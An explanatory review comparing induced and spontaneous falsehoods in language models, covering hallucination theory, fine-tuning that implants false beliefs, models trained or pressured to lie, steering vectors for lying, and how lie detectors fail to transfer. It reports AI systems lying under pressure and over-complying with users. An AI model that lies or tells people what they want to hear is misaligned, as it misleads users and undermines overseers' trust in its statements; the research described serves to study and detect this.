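# Induced and spontaneous falsehoods in language models: do findings about one hold for the other?

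## What are induced and spontaneous falsehoods, and why compare them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things as fact. Most of the false statements that users see are *spontaneous falsehoods*, which a model makes as a result of ordinary training, without anyone having trained it to make them. Researchers who study falsehood often use *induced falsehoods*, which a model makes because of deliberate fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. They fine-tune a finished model until it says something false, so that they know which falsehood they introduced. Much of what researchers know about lying and belief in language models comes from induced falsehoods. How far these findings hold for spontaneous falsehoods is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on which falsehoods one considers.

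Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The model then stated the higher temperature as fact.

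In both cases, a user would see a specific and confident error. But when asked for the birthday three times, the model gave three different dates, as one would expect if it had no date stored. The cake model does have an answer, which the experimenters supplied. A detector that works on the cake model might therefore have nothing to detect in the birthday error.

### How training produces a model's answers

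A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by neurons. The strength of each connection is called its weight. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model continues text in the style of its training text. Developers then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the answers developers want, which makes those answers more probable. Preference-based methods use comparisons in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train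 a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and uses the comparisons directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Commercial developers fine-tune models all the time, and an error that arises when they do is still spontaneous. Induced falsehoods come from an experimenter's intervention, most often *narrow fine-tuning*: further training of a finished model on data concentrated on one topic or behaviour. The cake model is a case of *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), in which researchers have a language model write many documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, then fine-tune a model on them. A false statement whose content was in the fine-tuning data is a *taught falsehood*. Fine-tuning can also do unintended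 damage, and a new error about a fact the model used to get right is a *side-effect falsehood*.

Many of these experiments do not change the model's original weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes them and adds small trainable matrices to each layer. If W is a frozen matrix of weights, the layer uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. An 8,000 by 8,000 matrix has 64 million entries; with an inner dimension of 16, B and A have 256,000 between them. On GPT-3, an early large model, the method could cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000. The added matrices are called an adapter, and the cake model is an off-the-shelf Llama 3.3 70B with an adapter. Pretraining shapes every weight in the network, which is reason enough to check whether pretraining and adapter training store a false claim in the same way.

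### Looking inside the model

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes while turning an input into an output. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, they change with every token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A *truth probe* is a linear probe trained on statements that researchers have labelled true or false. If it correctly classifies new statements, the activations carry information about truth in an easily readable form, though the model may not use that information when it answers.

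Steering is one way to test this. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair designed to draw a lie and the other an honest answer. They used the differences in the model's activations to extract a direction v associated with lying. While the model generated text, they added a multiple of v to its activations h, giving h + λv. A positive λ strengthens the lying and a negative λ suppresses it, with no retraining.

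Work on detectors often reports two scores. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of positive cases the detector flags and the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. If 50 of 1,000 statements are false, a detector that flags nothing is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't, so a detector whose threshold was set on one kind of falsehood may have a high AUROC on a new kind and still misjudge most cases.

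### Five kinds of false statement

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which develops a lie detector, counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model "knows" the right one, meaning that it answers correctly when simply asked the question. Hallucinations are often honest mistakes. The paper also distinguishes lies from the imitative falsehoods described in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), in which a model repeats errors from human text without any demonstrable sign that it represents them as errors. *HACK* (2025), a paper on types of hallucination, credits a similar distinction to a 2021 taxonomy by Evans and colleagues. In that taxonomy, an answer is dishonest if it conflicts with the model's "beliefs" and non-truthful if it conflicts with the facts, and either can occur without the other.

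The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that lies could count as a subclass of hallucinations or as something separate. Below, a *hallucination* is a plausible but false or unsupported statement given as fact, and it is spontaneous unless the text says otherwise. A *lie* is a statement that a model makes while representing it as false, with no motive required. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also requires an intent that the receiver accept the statement as true. A model's *belief* is what it treats as true, judging by its behaviour across contexts and its internal representations. The word doesn't imply that the model has a mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is similarly pragmatic, saying that a system has a belief to the extent that modelling it as an agent with that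 belief predicts its behaviour.

With those terms in hand, the birthday is a guess made in ignorance. The model has no answer, and produces one anyway.

A wrong answer caused by a failure of recall can look the same as one caused by ignorance. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sampled six answers to each question from three small open models. They counted a question as ignorance if no sample was right and as knowledge if all six were. When they changed the prompt, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had answered correctly every time, depending on the model, question set and prompt. Mistral-7B, for example, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific under a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers. A further instruction to be factual corrected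 between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but at most 3.2% of the errors made in ignorance. The study left out questions that a model got right only sometimes, so the boundary between the two kinds of error is surely less clear than these results suggest.

To measure recall failures, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it in a context resembling its original passage, and as known if the model could answer all four of their questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to know 25–33%. The second figure includes facts for which a model failed only one of the four questions, and the models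 can often retrieve many of these. Wikipedia is also about the best-covered source there is, so the models could still be ignorant of many other facts, such as private people's birthdays.

A *misconception* is a false claim that the model learned from false text in its pretraining data. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 generated the claim that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, which many humans also say. It also gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 (the product is 152,643), but that was because it had not learned to multiply reliably, rather than because it had learned a popular error.

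An implanted belief is a false claim that a model treats as true because of fine-tuning. Repeating the claim is weak evidence that the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues look for three further signs: whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles its representation of knowledge from ordinary training.

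The remaining kind is assertion against belief, or lying. Ren and colleagues got models that had not been fine-tuned to lie to do so. They asked about a fact neutrally, then again in a situation that rewarded a false answer. Of the early-2025 models whose rates they reported, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and two LLaMA models to lie, using dialogues in which a character named "Assistant 1" always told the truth and "Assistant 2" always lied. When answering as Assistant 2, the models then lied in response to questions that were not in the training data. The team concluded that the training had in some sense taught the models to lie and had not overwritten what they knew.

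| What the model represents | Spontaneous case | Induced case |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | A guess at a stranger's birthday | A new guess that appears after fine-tuning on unrelated facts |
| The right answer, which it fails to retrieve | The Java Trench in the wrong ocean | An error about a fact that fine-tuning made harder to reach |
| The false claim, as true | A misconception about knuckles | An implanted belief about cakes |
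| The truth, while it states something else | A false statement under pressure | The lies of "Assistant 2" |

The table has four rows for five kinds because a misconception and an implanted belief are the same state with different histories. Prompted lies, in which a researcher's prompt tells an ordinary model to lie, are common in laboratory work but don't fit the columns well. Nobody has trained the model to say that particular false thing, so the lie is not induced in the sense used here, but a user would be unlikely to come across it by chance either. Prompted lies are best kept as a separate comparison group.

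### Cause and state are separate questions

The terms "induced" and "spontaneous" describe how a falsehood came about. They don't specify whether the model believes it, which depends on what the model represents when it makes the statement. A model trained to say something false is therefore not necessarily lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned a reflex that maps the question to the answer without representing the answer as false. The paper surveys seven families of *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour so that they can study it, and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

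The same false content can also leave a model in different states. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught a model each of 12 false facts in two ways. One dataset came from an instruction to assert the fact and never admit that it is false, and the other from a coherent account of a world in which it is true. Both kinds of training made the model assert the falsehood, but a truth probe showed that the coherent account generally displaced the true fact more thoroughly. The falsehoods are induced and taught in both cases, with the same content, but some are much closer to lies than others.

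This is why we have to ask whether induced falsehoods resemble spontaneous ones separately for each row of the table. Suppose a probe detects the lies of "Assistant 2" but misses the invented birthdays. That could happen even if fine-tuning had not made the lies unnatural, because the model represents the right answer when it lies but has none to represent when it guesses. The informative comparisons are between misconceptions and implanted beliefs, or between lies under pressure and trained lies.

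### Why researchers plant falsehoods at all

A detector needs labelled examples, and few good ones come from ordinary use. Smith and colleagues point out that an output can't be labelled "knowingly false" just because it is false, since the model may be mistaken, for instance about an event after its training data ends. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that a chatbot trained on human feedback may produce convincing falsehoods that appeal to its raters' biases, but that such cases are rare, and subtle enough for human evaluators to miss. Making a model lie on demand produces a large dataset quickly.

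Fine-tuning also gives experimenters control over content. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used five false facts, including bad cake-baking tips and a wrong result for a Kansas vote on abortion. The standard training set for each was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or roughly 20 million tokens. The experimenters know exactly which claims the documents contain, can compare the model before and after training, and can repeat the experiment with a different number of documents. With side-effect falsehoods they lose part of this advantage, because no document contains the error and they have to search for it.

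Researchers hope for *transfer*, meaning that a detector, an internal direction or a remedy will work on a kind of falsehood it was not fitted to. Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector worked on several kinds of lie it had not been trained on. However, they did not test it on lies that arise as a by-product of reinforcement learning, the spontaneous case that a developer would most want to catch.

Known ground truth also has a limit, because the researcher knows what the training data said but not necessarily what the model now believes. Smith and colleagues had hoped to fine-tune a known belief into a model and then take it as given, but they came to think that researchers have to check for the belief afterwards, using much the same methods as in any other model.

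### Three ways for a finding to be valid

Researchers who want to rely on an experiment with planted falsehoods can ask three questions about it, and a good answer to one does not help answer the others.

*Internal validity* is the degree to which the experimenter's change caused the result. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether training on false facts leads to *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful or dishonest behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Any fine-tuning might disrupt a model's behaviour, so they built pairs of datasets that were identical except for one flipped fact. The models trained on the true versions stayed at the base rate of concerning answers. Since the topic, format and amount of training were the same, this is strong evidence that the falsity of the claim mattered.

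*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues argue that many tests of "honesty" measure accuracy instead. Their benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, and counts a lie only where the two conflict. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). A test that only checked answers against the facts could easily have made the larger models look more honest because they knew more.

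*External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds outside the cases in which it was obtained. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models that had been told to lie, then on 13 model organisms whose contrary beliefs they had verified in the models' written reasoning. For the three detectors that did not use this reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where chance is 0.50. The experimenters had produced both groups of lies. Applying findings about induced falsehoods to spontaneous ones is a larger extrapolation of the same kind, and it is harder to check because outside the laboratory there is usually no planted answer to score against.

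## How do falsehoods arise when nobody trains for them?

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would generally make some false statements even if its pretraining text contained no errors. For this error-free case, they derive a minimum error rate for any base model, whatever its architecture. Real training text does contain errors, which should push the rate higher.

### Writing valid statements is harder than recognising them

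The proof compares generating valid statements with a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to tell valid statements from errors. Half of the test's examples are valid statements from the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can serve as the classifier because it assigns a probability to every string. It classifies a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors.

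Let g be the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and m the share of test examples that it misclassifies. Then

g ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half the test. An error that the model mistakes for a valid statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds more than twice as much to g as to m. The model can also fail the test by giving valid statements too little probability. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its own probability below the threshold. Valid statements there can account for at most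 V/E of that probability, so the rest must fall on errors.

For birthdays, V/E is tiny (1/364), since each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The error rate therefore depends mainly on m, which is how often the model fails to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so m is low and misspellings are rare. Birthdays follow no pattern, so m is high for people whose birthdays the model has not seen.

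Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, because if the model could reduce its prediction loss by scaling the probabilities of all above-threshold strings up or down together, training would not yet have reached a minimum. A base model that never errs must therefore be badly calibrated. A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. For example, a database of questions and answers that returns "I don't know" to any other question never hallucinates, though it isn't a good model of the text.

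### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate depends on how many of them appear exactly once in training. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, a minor politician's twice, and those of three private people once each. Three of the ten mentions are singletons, so the *singleton rate* is 0.3. An estimator devised by Alan Turing uses this rate as the probability that the next birthday mentioned belongs to somebody new. The singletons matter because they indicate how many similar people the text left out, even though the model may well have memorised the three it saw.

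Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an early version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 version adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. If s is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and k the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

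g ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration, the second term is 2/364, or 0.005, and the third is 0.015. The model must then err on at least 18% of birthday questions. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum drops to about 8%. With 10,000, the bound is negative and therefore useless. But the bound is nearly exact for large N, because Kalai and colleagues also give a perfectly calibrated algorithm that errs on at most 20.1% of questions in the first example.

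Few real facts are quite this arbitrary. A person's name, for instance, gives some clue to their birthplace, which a model can use. The theorem also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, the error rate will be higher.

Models also make errors when no fact is missing. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contains the information needed, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and gets the correct answer, 1. Missing facts lead to a high m in the inequality because the data contain no pattern, and letter counting does so because the model can't use the pattern.

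### Why guesses survive fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune base models partly to stop them from making things up, so calibration to the training text can't fully explain a chatbot's errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

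They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing a birthday would lower the model's expected score.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not compare models trained under different grading schemes. Developers also train models to decline rather than hallucinate. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, a family of small open models, mentions fine-tuning data that encourage this.

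### A default refusal, and what switches it off

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". It has no information about a Michael Batkin, but the name of a sport fits there. When a user asks the same question of the model as an assistant, the reply is an apology for not being able to find a sports figure of that name. Fine-tuning added something that prevents the guess.

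Interpretability researchers have traced part of how these falsehoods arise using *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as sport or a particular celebrity. One group of features promotes "I can't answer that" responses, and appears to be active by default whenever the model is acting as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the refusal features, and the model answers "basketball". The name Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model declines to answer.

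Interventions partly support this account. When researchers activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport (sometimes chess). But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. The mechanism presumably involves a good deal more than these features.

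Hallucinations can occur when a model wrongly suppresses its refusal to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, and suppressing these features strongly enough made it refuse. A model can recognise a person without knowing a particular fact about them, so if recognition alone can switch off the refusal, a model will be most prone to make things up about people it knows only a little about.

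Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked more systematically for similar features in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and searched for directions that were active on known entities but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four categories. The best unknown-entity direction responds to a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the best known-entity direction responds to the real titles.

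Steering shows that these directions affect behaviour. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction to the smaller chat model's activations raised its refusal rate to almost 100%, and removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, though it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention was also large, since the added vector was about twice as long as the activations.

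The unknown-entity direction also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, copy facts about an entity to the position where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to unknown entities than to known ones, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known entities. A false "unknown" signal could in principle keep a model from using a fact it has stored.

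Ferrando and colleagues found the entity directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same directions control refusals in the chat model. Most likely, the signal formed during pretraining and was then adapted for refusals during fine-tuning.

They also examined the questions that a Gemma chat model answered when it could have refused. A single direction, read just before the answer began, predicted which answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, the same direction is active in passages about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. So a guess made in ignorance may leave a trace inside the model. But the trace marks a lack of information, while a truth probe is meant to detect that a statement is false.

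### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Features are spread over many neurons, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked whether individual neurons are enough to predict a hallucination. They sampled ten answers from a model to each of many general-knowledge questions in the TriviaQA dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without ever declining to answer. They then computed how much each neuron in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, contributed to its layer's output, averaged over the tokens of the answer itself.

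Gao and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict from these contributions whether an answer was wrong. A penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients forced most of them to zero, leaving a small set of neurons useful for the prediction. Those with positive coefficients, whose activity is associated with wrong answers, are the "H-neurons". They tested each classifier on new TriviaQA questions, on two other question sets (the second biomedical), and on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a made-up medicine. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

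| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities | Invented entities, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 67.2 | 74.3 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

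On the first three sets, random neurons scored between 53% and 68%, so the selected neurons do carry extra information. The results for invented entities are more uneven than the paper's claim of "remarkable robustness" suggests. For Mistral-7B, random neurons already reach 81%, and selecting neurons adds only ten points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier does worse than random neurons. It uses about 0.02 of every thousand neurons, or around nine in a model of that size, which may be too few. Accuracy also depends on a threshold fitted to TriviaQA, so the neurons might still rank the answers sensibly even if the threshold is wrong for this set.

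To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 while the models were running. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopt false claims from a supplied passage, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. The trend was not always smooth. For example, as the factor increased, Gemma-3-4B first became more likely to give in to the user's doubt, then less likely. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one symptom of it.

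This idea is appealing and fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, but none of the four tests measures how often the model invents answers to plain factual questions. In the test that supplies a passage, the prompt asks the model to answer from that passage, so going along with it is arguably correct. The experiment is decent evidence that the neurons influence compliance, but it is an extrapolation to say that they cause hallucinations.

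The evidence on where the neurons come from is better, and it suggests that their signal dates from pretraining, as the entity directions in Gemma 2 seem to. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base models of the chat models. The AUROC was above chance for all six models on all three question sets, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. Instruction tuning had also changed these neurons less than most. On a scale from 0 for the most altered neuron in a network to 1 for the least, the H-neurons of Mistral-Small averaged 0.97. The tendency was weaker in the Gemma and Llama models, where the lowest averages were not far above 0.5.

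### Does the signal carry over to other subjects?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, conclude that these neurons don't generalize across domains. Using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained the same general type of sparse classifier on each of six domains and tested each classifier on all six. The mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Classifiers trained on general knowledge reached only 0.51 to 0.63 on the other domains. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions.

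The two papers mean different things by "hallucination", which may be why this seems to contradict the results on biomedical questions and invented medicines. Gao and colleagues used short factual questions throughout and changed only the topic. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer, and their tasks outside general knowledge are mostly classification. The model has to label the sentiment of financial news, judge whether an action is morally wrong, decide whether code is vulnerable, or pick the right option in a legal or scientific multiple-choice question. A model that labels a neutral news item as positive has made a mistake, but it has hardly fabricated anything.

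When the model's task is itself classification, a classifier trained to predict its errors can also take a shortcut by detecting which answer the model gave. If a model overuses "yes" when checking code and "no" when judging actions, neurons that are active whenever it answers "yes" would predict errors on code and correct answers on morals. This could explain why some transfers scored far below chance (0.21 from code to morals in one model). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest instead that the mechanisms of hallucination in the two domains are opposed. The shortcut is the more ordinary explanation, but their data don't show which is right.

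Vaddi and Vaddi also read the poor transfer as a sign that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons. That is hard to infer from the neurons a sparse classifier picks, because if many neurons carry similar information, the penalty keeps some and drops others more or less arbitrarily. When they retrained classifiers on the same domain with different random seeds, on average only 47% of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both. Their method of measurement also differs, since they did not divide a neuron's contribution by the total output of its layer.

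The papers also seem to disagree about causation, but they measured different things. Vaddi and Vaddi measured accuracy and found that switching the neurons off entirely changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues measured compliance. The results can both hold if the neurons affect how readily a model goes along with a prompt but have little to do with whether its answers are right.

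The two studies mostly measure different things. Together they support the modest claim that a few neurons help predict wrong answers to short factual questions across several topics, but don't predict mistakes in general. A better test of whether the subject matters would keep TriviaQA's format and ask for short facts about law, finance and software.

### Errors by a model that has the answer

When a model gets a question wrong ten times out of ten, it usually doesn't know the answer or has learned a false one. Gao and colleagues kept only such questions, so they left out most cases in which a model knows the answer but fails to recall it. Simhi and colleagues used four kinds of prompt to provoke these failures on questions that a model otherwise always got right. The mildest added a request for factual answers. Another opened with a remark in the voice of some persona, and a third with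 a story, full of typos, about a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The last placed three other questions with wrong answers before the real question, for instance that the element with the symbol H is helium.

Even when asked for factual answers, the models got 4–5% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 8–12% on a harder set. After the wrong examples, the error rates were 11–18% and 16–24%. These errors count as spontaneous because nobody trained the models to make them and none of the prompts asked for a falsehood. The higher rates depend on contexts that the researchers designed to cause errors, so the lower rates are a better guide to ordinary use.

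A model's internal states partly show whether an error comes from ignorance or failed recall. Linear classifiers trained on these states sorted answers into correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge, with accuracy well above chance. A classifier trained on failures under one of the four prompts could also predict failures under another, which suggests that the failures share something beyond the wording that triggered them. Recall fails on different questions in different models, so a dataset of one model's recall failures is of limited use for studying another's.

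Models also contradict information in their input. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, had a small Gemma model summarise long texts and used a separate model to score how far each summary departed from its source. The features active while the Gemma model read the source predicted the score. In other experiments, with a different language model, they scrambled the word order of texts and found that more scrambling activated more features, especially in the middle layers. They propose that a transformer given unclear input relies on familiar concepts that have little to do with it. The two results are consistent, but they come from different models, and prediction alone doesn't show that the concepts activated by unclear input are the ones that cause errors in the summaries.

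### Misconceptions

The theorems on birthdays assume error-free training text. Misconceptions arise when the text contains errors. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of training text x. The loss has no term for whether the text is true, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 30% of the sentences about cracking one's knuckles say that it leads to arthritis, a well-fitted model will continue such a sentence with "arthritis" about 30% of the time.

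Kalai and colleagues mention misconceptions only briefly, as a case of "garbage in, garbage out" in which a model reproduces errors from its training text, and offer no theorem about them. A model guesses at a birthday because it has seen too little text about the person, and more of that text would correct the error. A misconception is already common in the training text, so more of the same would entrench it. It also appears in many different wordings and contexts, much as true claims do.

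Context can change which claim the model produces. A base model trained on both medical reviews and folk wisdom about cracking knuckles can continue either. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, while overconfident guesses have proved more persistent. This difference would be expected if the correct claim was often in the training text too, so that fine-tuning only had to make it more likely. Making some claims more likely than others cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training data.

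### How far is spontaneous falsehood one kind of thing?

All of these errors stem from training that rewards likely text. Guesses about unknown people and guesses about partly known celebrities probably also involve the same refusal mechanism, which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts might also disturb. An unknown-entity signal may also cause some failures of recall.

But the errors need different fixes. A different prompt can recover a stored fact but hardly ever a missing one. Reasoning letter by letter fixes the count of Ds but would not help with a birthday. A feature that signals missing information would not activate on a misconception, and a truth probe might not flag it either. The shared history of these errors is therefore a rather weak basis for predicting what a detector will find.

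This complicates any comparison between planted falsehoods and "hallucinations" in general. A benchmark of wrong answers mixes ignorance, failed recall and misconception in proportions that depend on the model and are probably changing. If the strongest models now store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that researchers test, as Calderon and colleagues found, a larger share of their remaining errors on such facts must be failures of recall. A detector for implanted beliefs could therefore score differently on the same questions from one generation of models to the next, even if it recognised each kind of error as well as before.

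## Does fine-tuning on new facts produce ordinary hallucinations?

Fine-tuning can make a model say false things even when all the training data are true. If the data contain facts the model didn't know, it may start to get other facts wrong, including some it used to get right. Of all induced falsehoods, these are probably the most like ordinary hallucinations, because nobody chooses their content and developers may cause the same errors by accident when they fine-tune a chatbot on human-written answers. Those accidental errors would count as spontaneous, even though they have the same cause as the ones in the laboratory.

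### Sorting facts by what the model knows

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that later work builds on. The researchers used questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which questions PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer, they gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness.

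A fact was "highly known" if the top answer was right every time (24% of the questions), and "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes (23%). It was "weakly known" if the top answer was always wrong but at least one random sample was right (17%), and "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong (36%).

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of a fixed size, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm, since removing them barely changed test accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned every training answer, and the more unknown facts the data contained, the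 lower its test accuracy was.

A straight line fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. By this formula, a model scores about 44% after learning a dataset of only known facts and about 29% after learning one of only unknown facts.

Test accuracy is a rough measure of side-effect falsehoods, because more than half of the answers were wrong even with the best training. The results by category are more informative. The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, for a model trained only on unknown facts.

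| Test questions | At the best point in training | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Maybe known | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The model's accuracy fell by 40 points on questions it had reliably answered correctly. Long training alone doesn't explain the drop, because a model trained for just as long on maybe-known facts still got 97.5% of the questions about highly known facts right.

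Gekhman and colleagues used real facts because they worried that made-up ones, though certain to be new to the model, might behave differently. This makes their experiment more natural than most work on induced falsehoods, but it covers only one model and uses 50 training passes, which is a lot.

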